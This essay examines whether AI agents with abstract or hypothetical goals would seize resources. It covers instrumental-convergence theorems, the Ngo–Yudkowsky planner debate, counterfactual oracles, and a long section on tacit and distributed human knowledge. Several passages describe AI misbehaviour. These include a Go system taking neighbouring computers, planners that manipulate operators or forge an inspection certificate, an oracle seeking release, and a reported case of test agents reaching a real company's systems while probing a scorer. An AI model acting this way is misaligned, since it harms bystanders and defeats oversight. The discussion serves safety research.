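Yudkowsky assumed that his readers already accepted "instrumental convergence", the claim that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek many of the same things, such as resources. One commenter objected that this depends on what the goal is about. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, chooses its moves as if it had a goal, but that goal doesn't concern the physical world. The commenter described AlphaGo as playing a single "platonic" game of Go, and it isn't trying to collect wins over time. Making it far stronger would not give it a reason to take over more computers, because it has no model of computers.

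The commenter thinks that what an agent's goal is about can vary independently of its intelligence. People care about physical events because they evolved to, and it would be a mistake to assume that machines do by default. The commenter added that agents with different goals don't always conflict. If you play chess against a very strong program but secretly only want to have more pawns after ten moves, you may get what you want, and the program can still win.

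The commenter also warned that developers train a program on a version of the game that runs on real hardware, not on the abstract game, and that the program may exploit the difference. Joel Lehman and colleagues reported such a case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Students had evolved programs to play a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program learned to make moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent a board large enough to include the move and crashed, so the program won by default. It exploited the limits of computer memory without having any model of memory. The commenter expected tricks like this to remain narrow and not turn into an interest in the whole universe.

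A second commenter replied that "it doesn't care about atoms" could describe three different systems:

- a system that can't think about physics at all;
- a system that can think about physics, but whose developers keep it from learning that a larger world surrounds its simulated one;
- a system that knows about the larger world but values only the game.

The second commenter thought a system that can't think about physics would be much safer than the others but less useful, and didn't expect developers to settle for one. A system kept ignorant of the world would be safe only while its developers could fool it, and it might be cleverer than they are. A system that knew about the world and valued only the game would be dangerous, because controlling the world is a good way to control the game.

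The two commenters disagreed mainly about the informed system, since AlphaGo can't think about physics. The first held that whether a simulation keeps running is a fact about our world and not about the game, so it lies outside the goal's domain. The second asked what the system would do if its programmers gave the other side an advantage in the middle of a game, and why it wouldn't take more hardware to think better and win more often. A goal about one domain can give an agent reasons to act outside it, just as someone who cares only about what happens a year from now still has reasons to act today.

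Each of them seems right about a different goal. If the system's goal is purely abstract, like the chess program's, every physical action gets the same score, so the system has no reason to take over a computer or even to display a move on a screen. If its goal is instead that the games played on its computer end in wins, the goal ranks physical events, even though it sounds like a goal about Go. Extra hardware could then help the system achieve it.

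The chess program's preferences among positions lead to organised behaviour in the world only because engineers connected its calculations to a screen and people use what appears there. Premise 3 is therefore right that a purely abstract goal gives an agent no reason of its own to do one physical thing instead of another. But an agent with such a goal can have large effects if people have decided in advance what its outputs will do. A planner for imagined situations would depend on people in a similar way.

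A trained system might have neither goal. A third participant pointed out that reinforcement learning produces habits that earned rewards in the past, and these may not amount to winning as many games as possible. To test this, they proposed training a network on two tasks about a board game with an added "cheat button". In the first task, the network would predict the result of a given move in a given position, and any move that included the button would lead to a win. In the second, it would choose a move in a given position, but pressing the button would make no difference. The network would then know that the button wins games. The participant wasn't sure whether it would press the button when choosing a move, but thought that developers could probably prevent this by making sure that rewards never depended on the button. If so, a system could know that an action would help it win and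 still not take it.

### Indifference and resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares give the case against the informed system a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide the universe into *n* regions and let the agent's utility be a sum,

$$U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n),$$

where *sᵢ* is what happens in region *i*. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. Actions in a region can use up resources or produce them, and the agent can spend what it gains in other regions. Roughly, Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if the agent can extract more from a region than it costs to do so, and has a use for the surplus elsewhere, then its best plan does not leave the region alone.

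For example, suppose a Go system has the goal that the games on its computer end in wins, and that it wins 90 per cent of them. Taking over the computers in the office next door would distract it enough to lower its chance of winning by 1 percentage point, but the extra computing power would raise the chance by 5 points. The best plan is to take them and win 94 per cent of the games. The system would do this without any hostility toward the people in the office, because their use of the computers adds the same amount to the score of every plan and so can't affect the choice.

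The result also shows that such an agent would leave the office alone if it already won every game, or if good security meant losing more than 5 points on the takeover. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise says that an agent that maximises utility has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over what it wants, except perhaps when its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future. It also questions whether training and commercial pressure favour agents that maximise in this way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that picks the best of its available plans, so their theorem has little bearing on a network that has learned only to make good moves, even if it knows about the office.

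Turner described a case where the agent has no reason to interfere. He imagined a universe in two halves, with people in one half and an AI in the other. Someone gives the AI a goal, and after that nothing can pass between the halves. If the AI's utility is the sum of a term for each half, then the expected utility of an action *a* is

$$E[U \mid a] = E[U_{\text{AI's half}} \mid a] + c.$$

The constant *c* comes from the people's half and is the same for every action. An AI that judges actions by what they cause therefore has no reason to harm these people or seek power over them, even if its designers chose its goal badly. It may still make terrible use of its own half. Turner argued that the danger depends on the environment as well as the goal.

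A region's safety depends on whether an agent can reach it and has a use for what it contains, so the agent's indifference doesn't protect it. Turner's AI might have strong preferences about the people's half but can't act on them, while the Go system can use what is in the office despite having no preferences about it. Real computers share buildings, electricity and networks with other things that people value, so they are much closer to the Go system's case than to Turner's.

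### Proving theorems and doing science

Mathematics looks like the best chance of getting something valuable from a system with no goals about the world. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that learns to prove theorems while a second system learns to set it harder ones. Ngo expected this kind of prover to surpass people without having real-world goals. He took GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent.

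Yudkowsky accepted a limited version of the idea. He imagined aliens who would save the world in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a difficult claim about the prime factors of whole numbers. He thought a "shallow" mind might find the proof with an enormous memory and a very deep search, using patterns learned from playing against itself, but he wasn't sure this would work. Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do.

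Yudkowsky worried about that deeper understanding. He thought that people do mathematics, like nuclear engineering, with abilities that evolved for other tasks, so he suspected that a system with a deep grasp of mathematics would have much of what it needs for other kinds of problems. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would also make it able to drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that.

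Ngo replied that, because human brains are so little specialised for science, it should be much easier to build a system as good as Einstein at science than one as good as Einstein at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that anyone who didn't know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate the difference in difficulty. He admitted that he had rarely managed to explain what they have in common. Without that explanation, his argument gives a reason to doubt Ngo's estimate but doesn't show how large the difference is.

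A computer can check a formal proof without any information about the physical world, but a scientist has to find out what happens in experiments. Someone training an AI scientist would therefore have to reward it partly for what happens in a laboratory, or for readings from the laboratory.

Even abstract work may require some planning. A participant in the 2022 discussion argued that an AI would need to choose its own thoughts in order to invent new concepts, as Claude Shannon did in 1948 when he introduced information entropy. For example, an AI helping to design a microscope might suspect a connection between lenses and some branch of geometry, choose to study that branch for a while, and learn from experience which kinds of thought are worth pursuing. The participant feared that such a system would realize it could make more progress if nobody could switch it off.

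That last step needs an extra assumption. A system choosing between two approaches to a proof has to predict where each line of thought will lead. It could be excellent at this and still have no information about the computer, the off-switch or the people who might press it, and it would need a model of all three to protect the switch.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher formerly at Yudkowsky's institute, has suggested how training might bring in this extra information. A system has limited computing power, so it does better if it concentrates on the problems it is likely to receive. People choose those problems, so a system can guess which ones it will receive by modeling the people and their world. Taylor noted that this matters less for well-specified problems such as formal proofs, where the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

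She then argued, more tentatively, that a system that models the world might come to care about it. Very general methods, such as exploring unfamiliar options and keeping many open, are useful in mathematics. A system that had learned to value these methods for their own sake might pursue them in the physical world too. It would probably be slightly worse at mathematics than a system that cared only about proofs, but it might be simpler, so training might produce it first.

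Taylor called this speculative and gave a reason to think it would not happen with networks trained to predict text. Training pushes such a network away from making a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict. She was therefore not very worried about the methods in use when she wrote. This reassurance is weaker for systems trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, because an early sacrifice can earn a larger reward at the end.

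A narrow task leads more directly to the outside world when people set it as a test. A mathematical problem is abstract, but the program that marks the answers runs on a physical computer, and an agent with a goal about its score has a reason to find out how that program works. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached a real company's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

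## Agents that plan only for hypothetical situations

A *hypothetical planner* is a system that outputs a plan for a described situation, whether or not that situation is real. A route planner is a simple example, since it can print directions across a town that doesn't exist if someone loads a map of it. Ngo suggested that a far more capable AI might work the same way, and could explain how to build a power station without having the goal of getting one built. If such a system is possible, people could get expert plans from a machine whose goals don't concern the real world.

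### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

The idea came up on 8 September 2021, the second day of their conversation. Ngo started from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, which seems to do this without pursuing any outcome. He asked why a planning system couldn't also produce plans without pursuing an outcome, and only write them down for people to look at.

Yudkowsky asked how the system would select its plans. If training rewards plans that people approve, the system is searching for outputs that lead to approval, which is an outcome in the world. If it selects plans that would really work, each plan is still a path to a chosen result. He thought a planner that doesn't steer towards outcomes was a contradiction, like water that isn't wet. He also doubted that having a human read the plans makes the system much safer. If an AI designs a molecular machine,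 it makes little difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

Ngo then specified that the system would receive a situation and a goal, and output a plan for getting from one to the other. When the situation is hypothetical, the plan would achieve the goal if someone in that situation followed it, but the system isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Ngo later summarised the difference by saying that an agent uses its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve its goals. The planner has the skills but doesn't use them in this way.

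Yudkowsky granted that such a system was coherent and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous" because it wasn't optimising our own universe. But he doubted that training on imagined problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about imagined situations, since natural selection favoured reproduction without producing people who care only about reproducing. He added that a plan that would kill its operators in an imagined situation might also kill them in a real one, and that anyone could describe the actual world to the planner and ask for a plan, which would make it the dangerous kind of system without any internal change. He concluded that the danger comes from the structure of planning, not from whether the system cares about reality.

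Soares expected some readers to object that the planner still differs from an agent, because even in a real situation it only describes what would work, whereas an agent does it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the difference is one line of code. For example, a program that prints a route for the delivery robot and one that drives the robot along it could be identical except for the last instruction. A slightly longer program could observe the corridor, describe it to the planner, carry out the first step of the plan and start again. This loop would be a goal-directed agent, because it would deliver parcels despite obstacles, even though the planner inside it only answers questions.

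Ngo replied that training could shape how a system does its work. If developers allowed only short, high-level plans, the system would have less room for manipulation. It might then spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on influencing the people who carry out the plan. He was thinking of systems that can do research beyond human ability, not of the limits of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that a designer of molecular machines that spent 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal. He also didn't expect an AI to separate persuading people from solving the problem, since both are steps towards a result. He added that he could easily write a program that printed the short plan "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but it would be both safe and useless because finding that plan takes no work.

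Soares later restated Yudkowsky's view as a claim about plans. He imagined a startup plan that would make almost anyone who followed it rich, whatever their competitors did. To be that reliable, the plan would have to include ways of noticing problems and recovering from them. The plan would be just as alarming if it came from something nobody would call an agent.

Yudkowsky's point about the line of code shows that a safe planner is not safe in everyone's hands. It doesn't show that a planner would become an agent by itself, because a person or the training process has to supply the line. Neither he nor Ngo had direct evidence about how often training would supply it. Ngo later told Filan that he accepts much of Yudkowsky's picture for extremely intelligent systems, where it becomes unnatural for an AI to plan about everything except people. He doubts that it applies as strongly to systems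 somewhat better than humans. As an example, he said that a dog that took over the world would, in an abstract sense, do very well by breeders' standards, but breeding hasn't pushed dogs' motives in that direction.

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that September, begins with the observation that AIs have met "grand challenges" such as chess with much less generality than people expected. This is a fair reason to expect specialised planners to go further than Yudkowsky thinks. But chess is an easy case, because the designers of chess programs could state all the rules.

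### Alexander's review and its readers

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the debate to a wider audience in *Practically-a-book review* (2022), which identified two possible safety features in Ngo's planner. The planner only gives advice, and it treats real and fictional situations alike. It would reason in the same way about how to end world hunger and how to defeat Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

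Alexander put little weight on the first feature because, if there were a safe and easy plan for a very important task, people would have thought of it already. The AI's plan is therefore likely to be one that they can't fully check, such as a design for molecular machines. One reader commented that following an AI's advice already amounts to letting it out of its box. Another pointed out that people build such a system for benefits they get only by carrying out its plans, and that they may fall behind their rivals if they don't.

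A third reader thought the image of a box was misleading, because it suggests a capable creature trying to get out. Running on a computer doesn't by itself give a program access to the operating system or its own code, and engineers would probably have to build that ability. This is a good objection to stories in which a planner escapes by itself. It doesn't answer the other two readers, because a planner can affect the world without such access if people act on what it writes.

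Alexander examined the second feature by imagining a perfect version of GPT-3 that could continue any text correctly. If someone gave it the opening of a paper that solves the problem of making AI safe, it would write the solution. But someone could also ask it what a malevolent, superintelligent AI would do in our present situation, and to answer correctly it would need an accurate model of such an AI. The system itself would have no malice, but anyone who connected its output to real equipment would have built the malevolent AI. Alexander feared that training could make this connection by accident, if acting like an agent earned more reward. He was convinced that this could happen, but couldn't say whether the chance was 50 per cent or 99 per cent. The thought experiment supports only the claim that it could happen, because it concerns a perfect predictor and doesn't address how training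 works.

People have been quick to connect such planners to the real world deliberately. A participant in a related online discussion recalled that in June 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Harnesses now similarly let models play games or use computers. Other programs can also consult a planner. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that an AI with real-world goals but little planning skill could use a language model that has no such goals to plan for it. A planner's safety therefore depends on which people and programs can query it.

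### An agent that values every outcome equally

A defender of premise 3 could reply to Ngo more bluntly that an agent with purely hypothetical goals can't affect anything, because such goals give it no reason to prefer one action to another, and an agent with no such reason has no effect on the world.

The first step, which also holds for the chess program's abstract goal, is easy to prove. Let *U*(*w*) be the value that the agent's goal assigns to an actual outcome *w*. If the goal ranks only imagined outcomes, then *U*(*w*) is the same number, *c*, for every actual outcome. The expected value of an action *a* is

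$$E[U \mid a] = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w) = c\sum_w P(w \mid a) = c,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Printing a plan, printing nonsense and switching itself off all have the value *c*, so the goal doesn't select any of them. A better world model would make the probabilities more accurate, but the total would still be *c*.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a machine in this position. It is an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions, and its operators always switch it off after it answers and before anyone sees the answer. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers or to tell them anything useful, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call the design safe and totally useless.

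The result counts in Ngo's favour as well as against him, because acquiring resources or preventing a shutdown would also be worth only *c*. But the proof covers only agents that are indifferent to everything that actually happens, and a trained planner might not be. For example, if engineers rate its plans during training, those ratings actually happen, and the planner might learn to prefer high ones. Flattering the engineers would then be worth more than other actions.

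The second step of the reply is wrong. If all actions are equally good by the agent's standard, something else determines what the machine does. In a hypothetical planner, that is the program its designers wrote or trained. Let *h* be the imagined situation and *V* the value of what happens there. The planner prints

$$p^* = \arg\max_p\; E[V \mid \text{plan } p \text{ is carried out in } h],$$

which means the plan with the highest expected value in the imagined situation. The formula doesn't mention actual outcomes, so it is consistent with a goal that values them all equally. But the output is highly structured. Very few of the texts that a machine could print describe a bridge that would stand up, and this one does. What happens after the machine prints it depends on the real situation and on who reads it.

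"Purely hypothetical goal" can therefore mean either that a program selects its outputs by how well they would do in an imagined situation, or that an agent has no preference between actual outcomes. The equal-value argument is about preferences between actual outcomes, but a planner is useful because of how it selects its outputs.

A participant in another online discussion similarly argued that a calculator is still only a tool when engineers put it inside a larger system that has preferences about the world, even though the larger system is more than a tool.

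A reader of the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between systems that reliably bring about an outcome and systems that choose by predicting consequences. A planner whose plans nobody uses predicts consequences but brings about none of the outcomes it plans for. If a team of engineers follows its plans, the planner and the engineers together form a system that does both. Yudkowsky replied that people should start with what a system brings about and only later ask how. This is a sensible way to judge the planner and the engineers together, but it can't show what the planner would do without them.

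### A bridge for an invented river

Suppose someone describes an invented river to a planner and asks for a bridge. In any year, the chance that the river rises more than *x* metres above its normal level is 10^(−*x*/2). The goal is the cheapest bridge with at least a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 years without water reaching its deck. A lower deck costs less, so the planner chooses 6 metres above the normal level, the lowest whole number of metres that meets the goal. At that height, the chance of water reaching the deck is 0.1 per cent a year, so the chance of 50 dry years is 0.999⁵⁰, or just over 95 per cent.

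Engineers now use the plan for a real river that matches the description in every way except, perhaps, the height of its floods.

| Real floods compared with the invented river | Yearly chance that water reaches the deck | Chance of 50 dry years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres lower | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| The same | 0.1% | 95% |
| 1 metre higher | 0.3% | 85% |
| 2 metres higher | 1% | 61% |
| 4 metres higher | 10% | 0.5% |

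The plan and its score are the same in every row because the invented river doesn't change. The effects, however, range from a reliable crossing to a bridge that is almost certain to flood, and the planner's goal doesn't favour either result. Much of the plan works even in the last row, because real steel carries the weight of the bridge as the planner assumed. If the imagined world had much weaker gravity than the real one, the plan would probably fail at every real river.

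The result also depends on who carries out the plan. Engineers who measured the river and found that its floods were 2 metres higher could raise the deck to 8 metres, which would restore the 95 per cent chance. A construction machine that followed the text exactly would still build the deck at 6 metres. Even careful engineers notice some differences more easily than others. They would see at once that a deck was ten metres too short, but they might not discover soft clay deep under the riverbed until the bridge was in use.

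The engineers could also give the planner their measurements and ask for a new plan. This would be good engineering, but it is also the step Yudkowsky warned about, because the described situation is now the actual one. Suppose the new description mentions an inspector who may close the site. If the goal is only to complete the bridge, the best plan might include a forged safety certificate. The planner has no preferences about real people, so it is not trying to deceive the real inspector, but engineers who followed the plan without checking it would deceive that inspector.

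A planner can even produce plans that correct for differences between the imagined river and the real one. If the description leaves the height of the floods uncertain, the best plan is probably to measure them first and then set the deck at the height they exceed once in a thousand years. That plan, a modest version of the self-correcting plan that Soares imagined, would give about a 95 per cent chance of success in every row of the table. If the description states the height, measuring would waste money, so the planner leaves it out. The people who write the description therefore help determine how widely the plan will work, perhaps without realising it.

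### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned their useless oracle into a useful one, the *counterfactual oracle*. People ask it for the value of some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months. Usually the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. But occasionally, at random, there is an *erasure*, in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

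If the oracle's answer is *o*, its reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o),$$

where *I_E* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer is the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If a share price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 has an expected score of −25, whereas an answer of 10 or 20 has an expected score of −50.

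Since the oracle earns nothing without an erasure, its best answer is

$$o = E(F \mid \text{erasure}),$$

the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. Suppose erasures happen once in every 1,000 questions. This divides the expected score of every answer by 1,000 and so doesn't change which answer is best. In the other 999 cases, people read an answer that the oracle chose as if they never would. A message that tricked them into releasing the oracle would earn it nothing.

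*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with a diagram of two parallel worlds. People read the oracle's answer in the actual world, but its reward depends only on the counterfactual world, where no one reads the answer. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and each company's profit became 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the predicted value. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

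The network learned only from cases in which its predictions were erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero when people saw the predictions, because the predictions changed the profits. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people see would score higher by predicting 10.5 for the same company. The profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the prediction would be self-fulfilling.

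People sometimes need a prediction that ignores its own effects. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. If an oracle predicts 40 deaths at a road junction and the council then rebuilds it, the prediction has been useful even if nobody dies there.

The experiment also shows that an answer can have effects that play no part in the system's goal. The published predictions raised profits by 30 per cent, although the network received no reward in those cases. The counterfactual oracle's goal isn't purely hypothetical, because erasures really happen and its reward then depends on real events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that comes closer, in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

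Armstrong and O'Rourke's design depends on an automatic scorer that the oracle can't manipulate, and it works only for questions that the scorer can mark. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to arrange to test it during an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may base its prediction on a world in which they have read the second one's answer.

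A planner would be harder to score than a predictor. Testing a bridge plan during an erasure would require building the bridge without anyone reading the plan. A simulated bridge would be cheaper, but the planner would learn to make plans that work in the simulation.

Removing the incentive to manipulate people doesn't make every answer harmless. For example, an honest prediction that a bank will fail might lead its customers to withdraw their money. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the oracle's influence directly by letting it choose only from a short list of answers. If every five-bit message is safe, the oracle can have 32 possible answers. Two five-bit oracles could together send 1,024 messages, some of which might be dangerous, so the operators have to check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. Ngo's suggestion of short plans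 has a similar advantage, but also a similar drawback, since shorter plans require their readers to know more already.

### What a hypothetical planner has to know

An agent that plans only for hypothetical situations doesn't always need information about the real world. If someone states all the rules of an invented game, the agent can plan from those rules alone. Planning a bridge is different, because nobody can write down everything relevant about steel, soil, weather and construction crews. The engineers can supply the width of the river and the height of its floods, but they would expect the agent to know how steel bends under a load. If it doesn't, they have to know this themselves and correct the plan. Premise 2 therefore still applies to the agent and its users together, though the users may have some of the knowledge.

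The planner's goal gives it no reason to check whether its knowledge is accurate. Suppose it believes steel is twice as strong as it really is and evaluates its plans in imagined worlds where this is true. Its bridges will do well there, so its scores will not reveal the mistake. The robot that had to repair a pump, by contrast, needed an accurate sensor to decide whether to try again. Someone other than the planner has to compare its plans with how bridges perform across real rivers.

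One reader of the conversation hoped to make planners safer by limiting what they know. Developers would teach the system physics and chemistry but hide most facts about people, and would use only designs they could test in simulations and isolated environments. This might work for a new alloy but would work less well for a whole bridge, because a plan that omitted suppliers, workers and inspectors would leave much of the difficult work to the engineers.

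Another reader pointed out that even the best Pac-Man player would be harmless, much like the Go program that can't reason about physics. This is less reassuring for a planner that can design bridges for real rivers, because it needs information about the world people live in.

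## How people come to build things and obtain resources

Engineers who build a bridge from a machine's plan use a lot of knowledge of their own, some of it from textbooks. They also rely on the skill of welders and the knowledge of suppliers they have never met. Premise 4 attributes what people build to their models of the world and their goals about it. Whether that is right depends on what *practical understanding* (the knowledge and skill that let someone get things done in real circumstances) consists of, and on how much of it any one person has.

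### Knowing how and knowing that

Many philosophers distinguish *know-how*, such as knowing how to swim, from knowing that something is true, such as that water is denser than air. Gilbert Ryle defended the distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), where he argued against the doctrine that an action is intelligent only if the person inwardly considers propositions while acting.

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't be defined in terms of knowing that certain things are true. As Hertzberg (2023) explains in *Acting automatically*, following instructions is itself a skill, since someone reading instructions for driving in a screw has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill consisted of knowing instructions, the reader would need a second set for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on, and could never start work.

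Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, they answer the regress by arguing that only intentional actions have to draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy person who tumbles by accident doesn't. Considering a fact is often unintentional too. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it. Having this thought requires no further know-how, so the regress stops.

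According to Stanley and Williamson, knowing how to swim means knowing that a particular way of moving is a way for you to swim. But a non-swimmer can learn this at the edge of the pool, when an instructor points to someone in the water and explains that the non-swimmer could swim like that too. The non-swimmer correctly believes this but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the non-swimmer knows the fact from watching, not in the "practical" way that knowing how to swim requires.

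Critics complain that thinking of swimming in a practical way sounds like already knowing how to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that the regress also returns, because a person could think of the fact in the right way or the wrong one. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already perform. A swimmer's knowledge would then be a set of instructions that break swimming into movements the swimmer can already make. This theory is clearer, but it concedes much of what Ryle wanted, since the instructions are useless to anyone who can't already make those movements.

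### Skills that people can't put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the word *tacit* for knowledge that people have but can't fully express. One of his examples, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the centrifugal force of the turn pushes the bicycle upright again. If the cyclist is leaning at an angle θ and moving at speed *v*, the force balances the lean when the radius of the turn is

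$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}.$$

For a lean of 5 degrees, the turning radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and a child could not learn to ride just by memorising it.

The cyclist doesn't need the formula, because they can steer into each fall and correct continually, much as a fielder keeps adjusting to a ball. The sociologist Harry Collins points out that the formula is useless to cyclists mainly because they can't calculate fast enough. On a small asteroid, where a bicycle would topple very slowly, a rider could measure the lean and work out how far to turn. So the example shows a limit of human bodies and doesn't prove that nobody could write the skill down.

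In the early 1970s, Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using only published descriptions. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Even these people couldn't always say what mattered. For example, the length of one electrical lead turned out to be important, but some builders had kept it short only because they were copying a working laser, so the knowledge was passed on without either side noticing.

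### Dreyfus on rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned observations like these into an argument against the artificial intelligence of his time, which mostly relied on rules that programmers had written. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe someone learning to drive. The instructor tells the beginner to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. This is wrong on a steep hill, so the beginner needs a rule for hills, but whether a hill counts as steep depends on the car and what it is carrying. Every rule assumes that everything else is normal, and no list of rules can spell out what "normal" covers. Experienced drivers seem to change gear by the sound and feel of the engine instead.

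The brothers also asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second while he played another strong player at five seconds a move. The adding left him little attention for analysing positions, yet he more than held his own. This is good evidence that a master doesn't have to reason consciously through each move, but weaker evidence that he uses no rules, because his brain could apply rules he isn't aware of.

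Trained neural networks avoid much of Dreyfus's argument, because nobody has to write down how to drive. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The computer still follows exact rules when it runs the network, but they are rules for arithmetic rather than for driving. Dreyfus accepted that networks escape his objection to written rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it had a body and needs similar to theirs. That is a claim about what networks can learn, so settling it requires evidence from networks rather than an argument about rules.

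### Knowledge spread across many people

Building a power station takes more skills than any one person has. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns passing circumstances, such as which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. A shipper may make a living from knowing this, but the information would be out of date before a planning office could collect it.

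Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a valuable new use for it, the price rises, and the owners of a canning factory on another continent start using less. They respond correctly to an event they may know nothing about. They still have to know how to make cans with less tin, which they can't learn from the price. Prices also leave out harms that nobody has to pay for, such as smoke from a smelter.

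The political scientist James Scott was interested in even more local knowledge. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes a mango tree in the Malaysian village where he did his fieldwork. Red ants were ruining the fruit. A neighbour, Mat Isa, knew that smaller black ants would lay their eggs in rolled palm fronds and that the two kinds of ant fight. He waited until black ants had settled in some fronds, then leaned the fronds against the tree, and the black ants drove the red ones away.

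Scott contrasts this kind of knowledge with German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and cut. The first planting grew well in soil that the old forest had enriched, but the second did much worse. Because trees grow slowly, the problem took about a century to become obvious. The foresters had an explicit model and used it competently, but it covered little except timber. Scott argues that large plans depend on local knowledge that the planners lack and often fail to recognise. He doesn't claim that local people are always right, and knowing about ants doesn't help with tasks such as designing a dam.

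In 2009, Thomas Thwaites, a design student in London, tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials and found out how much one person lacks. He bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart. It had about 400 parts, made of more than 100 materials. He decided to use only steel, mica, copper, nickel and plastic for his own.

He carried iron ore home from an old mine in a suitcase. Modern metallurgy textbooks were little help because they describe enormous industrial plants, so he followed a sixteenth-century treatise to smelt the ore in a furnace, using a leaf blower as bellows. The metal was too brittle to work, but he later got a small piece of usable iron with a microwave oven. He collected mica from a Scottish mountainside, extracted copper from the water in a disused Welsh mine, and got nickel by melting Canadian coins. BP wouldn't give him crude oil to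 make plastic, and a casing made from potato starch cracked, so he melted plastic rubbish.

The toaster took nine months to make and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times as much as the one from the shop. Its heating element melted about five seconds after he connected it to the mains. He could not have achieved even this alone, since the microwave oven, the leaf blower and the coins he used all came from the industries he was trying to do without.

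### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Thwaites didn't have to find his own food while he worked. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes people who did, in places they didn't know. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships into the Canadian Arctic. The ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men on the expedition died. Netsilik Inuit lived in the same region. In winter they hunted seals at breathing holes in the sea ice. A hunter had to find the holes under the snow, detect the seal's arrival and strike with a suitable harpoon. Even a clever sailor would have had to invent all this, as well as the clothing, the snow house and the lamp that burns seal fat, before he froze or starved. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik, and his crew survived both winters.

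In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia. The local Yandruwandha people had given them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began gathering and grinding it themselves. They ate large amounts but kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Henrich argues that the Yandruwandha made it safer partly by mixing the flour with plenty of water, and that the explorers had copied only some of their method. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party arrived.

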